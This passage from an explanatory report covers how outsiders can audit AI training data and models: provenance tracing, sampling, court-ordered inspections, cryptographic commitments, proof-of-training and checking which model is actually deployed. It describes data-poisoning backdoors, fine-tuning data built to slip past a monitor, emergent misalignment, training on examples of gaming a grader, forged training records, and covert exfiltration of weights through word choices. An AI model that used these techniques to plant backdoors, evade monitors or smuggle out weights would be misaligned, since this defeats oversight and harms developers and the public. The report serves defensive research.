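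Exact matching can miss copied code when variables and functions have been renamed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, which relies on an extended version of the infini-gram index, on code altered in this way. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each renamed variable interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that occur in many other programs. Someone could also rename variables deliberately to hide copied code from an exact search.

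### What a random sample can find

Searching works only if the reviewer knows what to look for. Sampling doesn't require that, and it is a very good way to learn what a dataset mostly contains. If a fifth of the documents in a random sample of 10,000 are computer code, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true share is between about 19.2% and 20.8%. That range is the same whether the dataset has a hundred million documents or a hundred billion.

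A random sample of a training dataset will mostly contain the most common kinds of document. The later-training data for OLMo 2 32B does much to shape the model's behaviour, but it makes up only 1.7 million of the 3.2 billion documents, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five of them. A reviewer who cares about behaviour should draw a separate sample from each stage of training.

Rare items are harder still. A clean sample of 10,000 documents, as noted earlier, leaves room for about 3 bad ones in every 10,000, and the same reasoning gives the sample size needed for anything rarer. If a fraction *f* of the documents are bad, each random draw misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* draws all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer needs

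(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is about −*f*. Suppose there are 250 bad documents in a billion. Then *f* is 0.00000025, and the reviewer has to draw about 12 million documents, of which about three will be bad. Reading them at a minute each would take 100 years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise the three bad ones.

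The figure of 250 comes from an experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

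Larger datasets therefore don't make poisoning harder, but they do make the poison harder to find by random sampling. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A reviewer who picked tokens at random and read the document around each one would need about 86,000 draws to find the poison in the smallest model's data and 1.9 million in the largest model's.

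The figure of 250 may not hold for larger models or other backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters in this way, and when they gave another model a language-switching backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Teaching a model to write gibberish is also fairly harmless, and software can easily spot documents full of random tokens. A more dangerous backdoor might take more or fewer examples. The researchers did get a similar result when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

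In practice a reviewer would have software screen every document instead of reading a sample. That removes the sampling problem but creates a problem of false alarms. A tool that wrongly flags one document in a thousand would flag about a million in a dataset of a billion, and at most 250 of the flagged documents would be the ones the reviewer was looking for.

### Tracing an output back to the data

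Sometimes the reviewer starts from something the model wrote and wants to know where it came from. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public, in five steps:

1. Find the longest runs of text in the model's response that also occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most unusual of these, up to one for every 20 tokens of the response. The software multiplies together how common each token in a run is, and prefers the runs with the lowest result.
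3. Fetch up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge runs that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the response.

In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. The test covered the model's whole training set of 4.6 trillion tokens and ran on a machine without graphics processors. This is fast enough for members of the public to use the tool while chatting with the model, which is the use Liu and colleagues built it for. A reviewer who needs every match would have to query the index directly, because steps 2 and 3 discard most matches.

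A match shows that the model's words appear in a training document, but not that the model wrote them because of that document. A document influenced an answer if a model trained without it would have answered differently. In one of the paper's examples, OLMo solves a math competition problem, and OLMoTrace finds a line of the working in the later-training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have learned the step from that document, but it may equally have learned it from other texts on combinatorics or worked it out. In those last two cases, deleting the document would probably not change the answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the matched documents as causes of an output, or even as evidence for its claims.

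Training data can also influence a model's output without matching its text. A model trained on thousands of rude replies may become rude in words that none of them used. To detect this, researchers use training data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if certain examples were added or removed. The established method, influence functions, uses the model's gradients, so the reviewer needs white-box access as well as the data. Liu and colleagues call this method intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens.

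Attribution is more practical for the smaller datasets that developers use in later training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applied it to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad data, such as incorrect medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Training on one 5% subset of the bad data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a different subset of the same size. Simply counting bad examples can therefore mislead reviewers about how much harm a dataset does.

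### Data that looks harmless

The bad examples discussed so far were recognisable as bad. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a test of whether harmful examples have to be recognisable. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce fine-tuning examples that would make a small test model misaligned without being caught by a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

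The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage. It could practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker normally couldn't do, and the monitor is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often such data occurs in real training sets, but it does show that a clean result from a screening tool doesn't prove the data is safe. Training data can also cause harm without an attacker disguising it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites several papers in which harmless or unrelated training data led to misalignment.

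Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where even testing the suspicious data directly would miss the danger. They told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its replies, which contained numbers and no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these replies, it never answered in German.

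Then they added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The poisoned data could not create this backdoor without the clean data.

Longer training was not the reason. A model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps gave no German answers. With twenty times as many poisoned lists, at most 4% of answers were German.

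The number lists rely on a strange effect called subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait to a copy of itself through data that has nothing to do with that trait. But Clarke and colleagues got similar results without it:

- **Bird names.** They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from "Michael", each answered with a bird name that went out of use after the 1830s. The model then answered Michael's general questions like somebody from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 examples with other users and bird names still in use today, the figure rose to 71.9%.
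- **Cheating on tasks.** They fine-tuned the model on examples of an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, each with a standing instruction that asked for this. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before any training. When ordinary answers under an ordinary instruction made up 80% of the data, the figure was 15.7%. Under the ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%.

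Their explanation is that the poisoned examples leave it unclear what the trait goes with. In every one of them, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) occur together, and training mostly links the trait to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so the only thing left to link it to is the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for *L*, the fraction of the trait that the model picks up and shows in response to the trigger:

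*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *m*))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is the similarity between the two tasks, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The constant *c* is much larger because a name is a small part of each example. With the paper's values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, *L* stays at 0.03 regardless of the amount.

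The researchers chose those constants to illustrate an idea, so the resemblance to the measured 72% is not evidence for that idea. The formula also can't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. But the formula fits the finding that the clean data has to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

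This is a problem for anyone who audits data piece by piece. A careful reviewer might set aside the 5,000 unusual lists, train a small model on them, see nothing wrong and approve them. Whether the same would happen with a leading model is unknown. Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments used two small language models and poison that the researchers made themselves. They tested fine-tuning but not pre-training.

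Reviewers who inspect a dataset can determine whether it contains an exact text and get a good estimate of its overall mix, provided they have separately established that the dataset is complete. They can also show that a developer's claim to have removed something is false, but not that the data is safe, because the effect of each part depends on the rest and on how the developer trained the model.

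A reviewer who also has the model could do better. They could list any features that mark out one part of the data, such as a name, template or standing instruction that appears in every example from one source, and try each of them on the finished model. This would probably have exposed the backdoor in the German experiment, since the name Michael was in every poisoned prompt and none of the clean ones.

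### An inspection under court order

Outsiders have examined the training data of leading closed models in copyright cases, where a judge can order access. Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates, Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI over the use of their books, and in 2024 the two sides agreed on terms for an inspection. According to Futurism, it was the first time OpenAI had let an outside party see its training data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge adopted the agreement. The plaintiffs' representatives would work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer cut off from the internet and other networks. Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court later ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset in its original format, but kept the dataset's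 size and technical specifications secret.

A protocol from another authors' case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, shows in detail how such an inspection can work. Lawyers for both sides signed the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) and submitted it to the federal court in San Francisco for the judge's approval. Its main terms were:

- **Room.** The authors' team could work at Anthropic's offices or another secure location from 9 to 5 on business days, and had to give five business days' notice after the first visit. Each person had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, show government photo ID and sign in and out. Anthropic could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
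- **Machines.** The computer had no internet access. It came with a directory of the training data, a short description of how the files were laid out, and the programming language Python with four common packages for analysing data and text.
- **Search rights.** The team could ask for more search tools, and could supply its own software five days ahead at its own expense. Anthropic could object.
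- **Notes.** The team could not bring in phones, cameras or drives. It could take notes by hand or on a laptop that Anthropic provided, and take them away at the end of the day. The notes could list the names of files and items but could not copy any of the data.
- **Copies.** To take away an extract for use in court, the team had to save it in a "Print Request" folder with its file name and line numbers. Anthropic then had five business days to hand it over or object that the request was excessive or unjustified. If talks failed, the judge would decide.

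These terms cover permissions in detail but little else. The protocol did not guarantee an index, so the authors' experts might have had to write their own search programs and run them over the raw files. It also did not define which data Anthropic had to provide, leaving the two sides to discuss that "in good faith", so a reviewer could follow every rule and still search the wrong files.

Reviewers can lose work partway through a search, as happened in OpenAI's dispute with *The New York Times* and other news publishers. OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines to search its training data for their articles. Their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since November 1, 2024, according to Dataconomy (2024). On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines, according to a letter from the publishers' lawyers quoted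 in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not their names or folder structure.

OpenAI gives a different account. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that a change of set-up, which the *Times* had requested, wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the *Times* should not have been using for storage. It says that no data was lost and that the *Times* only needed to run its searches again. Whoever is right, the publishers were keeping their only working copy of the results on a machine that OpenAI controlled. A protocol could avoid this by requiring a daily backup that neither side can alter.

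The larger dispute is about whether OpenAI could have run the searches itself. On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise the company. Their lawyer Steven Lieberman accused it of "making misrepresentations" for two years about its ability to search its training data and chat logs for their work (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, Associated Press, 2026). The publishers based this on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which outsiders can't assess because the public version is largely redacted, according to *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), reprinted from the *Times* itself. OpenAI did not immediately respond to either report, and has denied wrongdoing in the case as a whole.

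By early November 2026, the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*) and were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial. Searching for one passage from each work would take about 60 hours with an index as fast as RedPajama's.

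## Checking that the data and model shown are the ones used

The court inspections described above relied on the developer to supply the right files. A dishonest developer could delete embarrassing files or give reviewers a better-behaved model than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

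To back up the claim "We did not train this model on X", a developer has to prove three links.

| Link | How a dishonest developer could break it |
|---|---|
| From the dataset to the training run | Train on everything, then show reviewers a cleaned dataset |
| From the training run to the weights | Show the records of a clean run, but hand over weights from another |
| From the reviewed weights to the deployed system | Let reviewers test one model and serve the public another |

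### Hashes, Merkle trees and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a file's hash as a commitment, without revealing the file, and later prove that the file has not changed.

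A Merkle tree does this for many files at once. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe it as a tree in which each leaf is the hash of some data and every other node is the hash of its children. Suppose a dataset has four files: A (web pages), B (books), C (code) and D (example answers). With ∘ meaning "joined end to end", the developer calculates:

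1. *a* = H(A), *b* = H(B), *c* = H(C), *d* = H(D)
2. *ab* = H(*a* ∘ *b*), *cd* = H(*c* ∘ *d*)
3. root = H(*ab* ∘ *cd*)

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that C was among the four files, it gives the reviewer C, *d* and *ab*. The reviewer hashes C to get *c*, combines that with *d* to get *cd*, combines *ab* with *cd*, and checks the result against the published root. The reviewer never sees A, B or D. For a dataset of a billion files, the proof needs only 30 extra hashes.

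Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that reviewers gain an advantage if the developer has to commit to its records without knowing how the reviewers will check them.

But a commitment proves only that the files are unchanged. If the developer also trained on a fifth file, E, and left it out of the tree, every check above would still succeed. The checks would also succeed if D were in the tree but the developer had never trained on it. If Moonshot had published a root for Kimi K3's training data before the accusations, it could not have cleaned up the listed files afterwards, but reviewers still would not have known whether the list was complete.

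Model signing applies the same idea to weights. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the developer lists the model's files with the hash of each, then signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. The software works for models of any format or size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

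A reviewer can use a valid signature to confirm who signed the model and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show how the model was trained, because a developer can sign any model, including one trained on pirated books.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

A reviewer can check that the weights came from a particular training run by repeating part of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* as a way for people to show that they had trained a model rather than stolen it. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data was used between them. The reviewer loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint, accepting any difference within a set tolerance because honest re-runs vary slightly. To save work, the reviewer could re-run only the intervals with the largest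 weight changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that forged records contain big jumps.

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described forgeries that combined made-up checkpoints with slightly altered data. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that those attacks either could not be reproduced or worked only under settings a checker could easily avoid. They also found forgeries that took less computation and were harder to stop. One claimed steps so tiny that the errors always fell within the tolerance, even when the checker re-ran every step. Another exploited the rule for choosing which changes to re-run, with the forger training honestly for the few the checker would pick and making up the rest.

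Forged training records are a particular problem for claims about data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that a successful forgery makes a model appear both to have been trained and not to have been trained on the same items. A developer that denies using certain data can also forge a record more easily than a model thief can, because it has the true record to work from and can spend as much computing power on the forgery as it spent on the original training. Proof-of-learning was meant only to make forging a record take more computing power than training a model.

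### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on this harder problem. The reviewer in their method receives the data, the weights and the code, and has to keep them secret. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data (*d*₁ to *d*ₙ), joins the hashes together with a random number *r*, and hashes the result to get a seed: *s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*).
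2. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order are held out, and the model never trains on them.
3. The developer trains the model, saving checkpoints, and gives the reviewer a "training transcript" made up of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
4. The reviewer confirms that the last checkpoint is the model under review, recalculates the seed, and checks the starting weights and the data order against it.
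5. For every segment (the training between two checkpoints), the reviewer tests a small sample of the claimed data for signs that the model had just trained on it.
6. The reviewer re-runs any segment that looks suspicious, plus some chosen at random, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The seed makes it hard to edit the dataset afterwards. If the developer deletes one document before showing the data to the reviewer, the seed and the order of the remaining documents change, so the checkpoints no longer match the data. The developer also can't design data to push the weights in a convenient direction, because it has to choose the data before knowing what the weights will be when the model trains on it.

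The test in step 5 relies on the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, which is higher the worse the model's predictions are. For an item *d* and a checkpoint *W*:

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on the held-out data − loss on *d*

This score jumps when the model trains on *d* and then gradually fades. If the transcript is accurate, the average score for each segment's data should usually peak at the checkpoint right after that segment.

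The same scores give an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. Suppose the reviewer picks a threshold such that 10% of held-out items have a smaller jump in memorisation. Skipped items should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the threshold too. If only 4% of the claimed training items fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 40% of the claimed items.

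Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They also examined public checkpoints of three Pythia models, the largest with a billion parameters. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, but in the smallest one it became faint near the end of training. Testing 1% of the data added about 1.3% to the compute needed for training, not counting any re-running.

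They then simulated four kinds of cheating.

| What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins the records of two different runs | The weights jump suddenly, and later checkpoints show no memory of the data from before the join |
| Makes up checkpoints between two real ones | The made-up checkpoints show no sign of recent training on the claimed data |
| Skips some of the claimed data | Too many claimed items look like held-out ones, even when the developer skipped only 5% |
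| Trains on extra, undeclared data | The weights move unusually far, and re-running the segment gives a different result |

The method is weakest at detecting undeclared data, which is what matters for a "not X" claim. The developer can calculate the seed from the clean dataset and then mix in other material during training. The memorisation test can't detect this, because the reviewer doesn't know which texts to test. Re-running did expose the added data in experiments where the researchers increased one segment's data by 50% with more of the same kind of text, or by 5% with computer code. But they say that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would escape detection, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

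It also misses small direct edits to the weights, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data is not known in advance. A short round of training on a rival's answers, which critics might suspect in the Kimi K3 case, would be hard to detect this way.

The memorisation test is also weak against a developer who trains on all the claimed data but tampers with the updates. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) used tampered updates to change particular predictions in a small language model. The attack succeeded 86% of the time whether or not it had to pass the memorisation test. They did not try it against the full method, in which the reviewer also re-runs segments.

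### How many segments to re-run

The arithmetic is the same as for finding rare documents in a random sample. If a share *q* of the segments is false and the reviewer re-runs *k* segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If 5% of the segments are false, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, since the chance of finding none is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. If 1% are false, the reviewer needs 299 checks for the same chance.

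The number of checks does not depend on the length of the run. With 1,000 segments, 59 checks repeat about 6% of the training, and with 10,000 shorter segments they repeat only 0.6%. But shorter segments require storing more checkpoints. For a million-step fine-tuning example, Su and colleagues calculated that keeping the evidence for every step would take about 90 terabytes, compared with 46 gigabytes for every 2,000th step.

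If one segment in 1,000 is false, a reviewer who re-runs 59 segments has only about a 6% chance of finding it, and would have to re-run 950 for a 95% chance. A single segment can hold enough data to create a backdoor. In the GPT-2 experiment, a segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the 250 poisoned documents that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models would easily fit inside one.

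The formula also assumes that the developer commits to its records before learning which segments the reviewer will choose, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. The second assumption is often wrong, because re-running an accurately recorded segment doesn't reproduce it exactly either.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round numbers, and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, then 1, gives 1. But if the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, it rounds the result to −65,504 because the format can't hold −65,503, and the total is 0.

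Different chips split up and order sums differently. Badash and colleagues ran one short calculation, whose true answer is 0.002, on two NVIDIA chips. The A100 got 0.0020 and the L40S got 0. Such differences add up over a long training run, so two runs that follow the same procedure end with different weights. Comparing hashes of the weights is then useless, because changing the last digit of one weight changes the whole hash.

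Re-running training on a different chip can change the resulting weights. A reviewer can allow for this by accepting any result within a tolerance, as Choi and colleagues do, but a dishonest developer could then hide some undeclared training data. If a few undeclared documents change the weights less than a different chip would, the reviewer could re-run the segment that used them and still approve it.

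The alternative is to make the re-run match the original exactly. According to *EigenAI* (2026), this is possible if both sides use identical chips and software under controlled conditions. Srivastava and colleagues achieved an exact match across three types of NVIDIA chip, with models of up to 117 million parameters. In their method, the trainer calculates at higher precision than the final weights need, rounds regularly, and records the direction of rounding in close cases so the auditor can round the same way.

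When training can be re-run exactly, Merkle trees can be used to find where the trainer's and auditor's runs first differ. Each builds a tree from their own checkpoints, and they compare roots. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge then only has to re-run the step that produced that checkpoint to see who is right.

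Badash and colleagues worked out exactly how several NVIDIA chips round and add. Their software reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, and every result they tested matched to the last digit. The auditor needs to know which chip the developer used, but the developer doesn't have to change its software or slow down. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training but not the only one, and the researchers did not reproduce a full training run.

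### Newer systems

OVIG, from Su and colleagues, is one of two systems from 2026 that aim to make these checks take little enough work to use routinely. It is for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The trainer commits to its checkpoints with a Merkle tree before a random draw decides which training intervals a committee will re-run. The committee compares gradients, allowing for differences between chips that the researchers measured in advance on honest runs. In the intervals it examined, OVIG caught every attack the researchers tried, including one that left out a tenth of each batch of data. It wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals.

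Re-running 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the computing cost. In the fine-tuning example, that meant checking 25 of 500 intervals. By the formula above, 25 checks have about a 72% chance of catching a trainer who faked 5% of the intervals. Because these checks can miss cheating, OVIG also requires a deposit, $493 in this case, which the trainer loses if caught. The risk of losing it may deter a contractor from cutting corners on a small job, but a company hiding a serious violation could have far more at stake.

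*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that produces the evidence on the developer's computers during training. At every update, the software records hashes of the data and a fingerprint of the weights in a signed chain, in which each entry depends on the one before. It also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that they match the record. A reviewer can later ask whether a particular text was in the training data. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system almost always detected added, removed and substituted data at the levels that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. In the main tests, training took at most 19% longer.

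In those tests, however, the researchers spread the false data evenly through the run. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, a developer who swaps the data in a single update has a 99% chance of going undetected. The system also depends on a signing program that runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it, but a leading AI company has the staff and time to try. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, which a later section covers, could replace that assumption with stronger guarantees, though they have drawbacks.

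Researchers who study how countries could check each other's AI projects have suggested getting evidence from the hardware. In one proposal described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, or a hash of them, ideally signed by the chip. A false transcript would then have to match snapshots that the developer couldn't edit. The report estimated that this was one to five years away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes also accounting for the developer's computing power, which would limit how much of it the developer could use to forge records.

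None of the experiments here involved a model anywhere near the size of today's leading ones.

### Matching the deployed model to the reviewed one

A reviewer who has the weights can hash them, but can't see which files the developer's servers load when a customer asks a question. Providers may have commercial reasons to serve a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a company that advertises Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters but serves the 70-billion version without saying so. The company could also serve a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and money.

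The reviewer can run the approved weights on a set of prompts, send the same prompts to the public service, and compare the answers. This takes far fewer queries if the service also returns probabilities. The prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a provider could recognise standard test questions and send only those to the approved model. The reviewer should also repeat the comparison, since a provider could serve a different model to only some users.

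Comparing answers detects some changes to a model better than others. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three statistical methods on small open models. None could reliably distinguish Gemma or Mistral from copies quantised to 8 bits per weight. The paper's own method was better at detecting hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training, and it outperformed the other two methods in all six of those tests.

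If a quantised copy's answers are that similar, most of a review's findings probably apply to it too. But rare failures may not show up in the comparison. Even if a reviewer shows that the two models' failure rates differ by at most 5 percentage points, the public version could still fail once in every 25 uses when the reviewed one never did.

Quantisation also changes every hash, so the reviewer can't use a signature on the original weights to verify the quantised copy. The developer could sign the quantised files separately and give the reviewer the conversion software. Converting a model takes much less computing than training it, so the reviewer could repeat the whole conversion and compare hashes, as long as the software gives the same result each time. The reviewer should still rerun the most important tests on the copy.

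Later updates cause the same problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. With every update, a developer could publish a new commitment that covers the weights, standing instructions and filters. Reviewers would then know that something had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

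That still relies on the developer to report each update and to serve the version it has listed. In an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements linking the training data to each answer. According to the draft, no system in commercial use signs its answers in a way that ties them to a particular model version and its training data.

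## What developers risk by opening data and models

Choi and colleagues' method for checking a training run requires the developer to give a reviewer its data, code and checkpoints, and to trust the reviewer to keep them secret. If the reviewer fails to do so, the damage depends on which material leaks.

| What leaks | Access that exposes it | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | White-box access with a copy of the files, or control of a machine that holds them | The company, and the public if the model has dangerous abilities |
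| Training methods | Outside-the-box access to code, settings, logs and staff | Mainly the company |
| Details of the model's design | Grey-box access to probabilities | The company |
| The model's abilities, through imitation | Black-box access in huge volumes, especially to the model's reasoning | Mainly the company |
| Personal or licensed data | Outside-the-box access to datasets and usage logs | The people described and the owners of the works, then the company |
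| Ways around the safeguards | Access to filters, fine-tuning or versions without refusal training | Mainly the public |

The last column matters because a company can choose to risk its own profits, but it can't consent on behalf of people whose medical details are in a dataset. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by reviewers unlikely, and think safeguards from other industries could deal with most of the risk.

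### Why weights are hard to carry off

A thief who wants the weights has to move a very large file. Over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second, a terabyte of weights takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁹ bytes per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

If the only way out is a channel capped at 100 megabytes a day, it takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁸ bytes per day = 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* is an early proposal to protect model weights by limiting the total amount of data that can leave the servers. Emails and source code are small enough to slip out under such a limit, but weights are much larger, so it might protect them even from someone who had taken over the servers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that the company had set preliminary limits on outbound traffic for Claude Opus 4 and required two people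 to authorise any access to the weights.

A public service can't work under such a tight cap. According to a rough estimate in the discussion of *Text compression can help secure model weights*, OpenAI's models write about a terabyte of text a day, so a limit high enough to allow all of it would delay someone stealing the weights by about a day. A review needs to send out far less text. A hundred megabytes holds around 16 million words, which is plenty for test results.

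The cap is too small for exporting many activations, though. In a model whose layers are 8,192 values wide, one layer produces about 16 kilobytes per token at two bytes a value, so a reviewer could export that layer's activations for only about 6,100 tokens a day. A reviewer who needs activations should analyse them on the developer's machines and take away the results.

The 27-year estimate also assumes that the thief wants an exact copy. If the model still worked after tenfold compression, stealing it would take 2.7 years. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) nevertheless counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences, though they don't stop someone from carrying the model out on a drive.

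Someone who controls the server could also hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers by encoding them in the choice between equally plausible words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit this. A model picks each word using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted server can use the same seed to work out which word the model should have picked, and flag any other. Some honest answers will also be flagged because of the rounding differences that complicate re-runs of training, and a thief can disguise altered words as these differences. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that the check would increase the time needed to steal a terabyte from about a day to more than 200 days.

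### Short secrets

A training recipe might fill 20 pages, or about 50 kilobytes of text. Under the 100-megabyte cap it would be out in 43 seconds.

Checking the model's word choices doesn't solve this either. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a detector that adds up weak evidence over many answers. On the four models tested, it needed a median of 6 to 14 answers to catch attackers who did not know the seed. But on one model, an attacker who knew the seed could send 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off the alarm. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400, or roughly 30 answers.

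People who know a training method can leak it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that drew on 20 specialists, found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. Participants said that some of the field's most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call. They rated leaks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

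Charnock and colleagues warn that reviewers who work for several rival developers could pass on know-how without meaning to. A non-disclosure agreement can stop a reviewer from describing a method, but it's harder to prevent questions that hint at it, such as asking another developer why it hasn't tried something similar.
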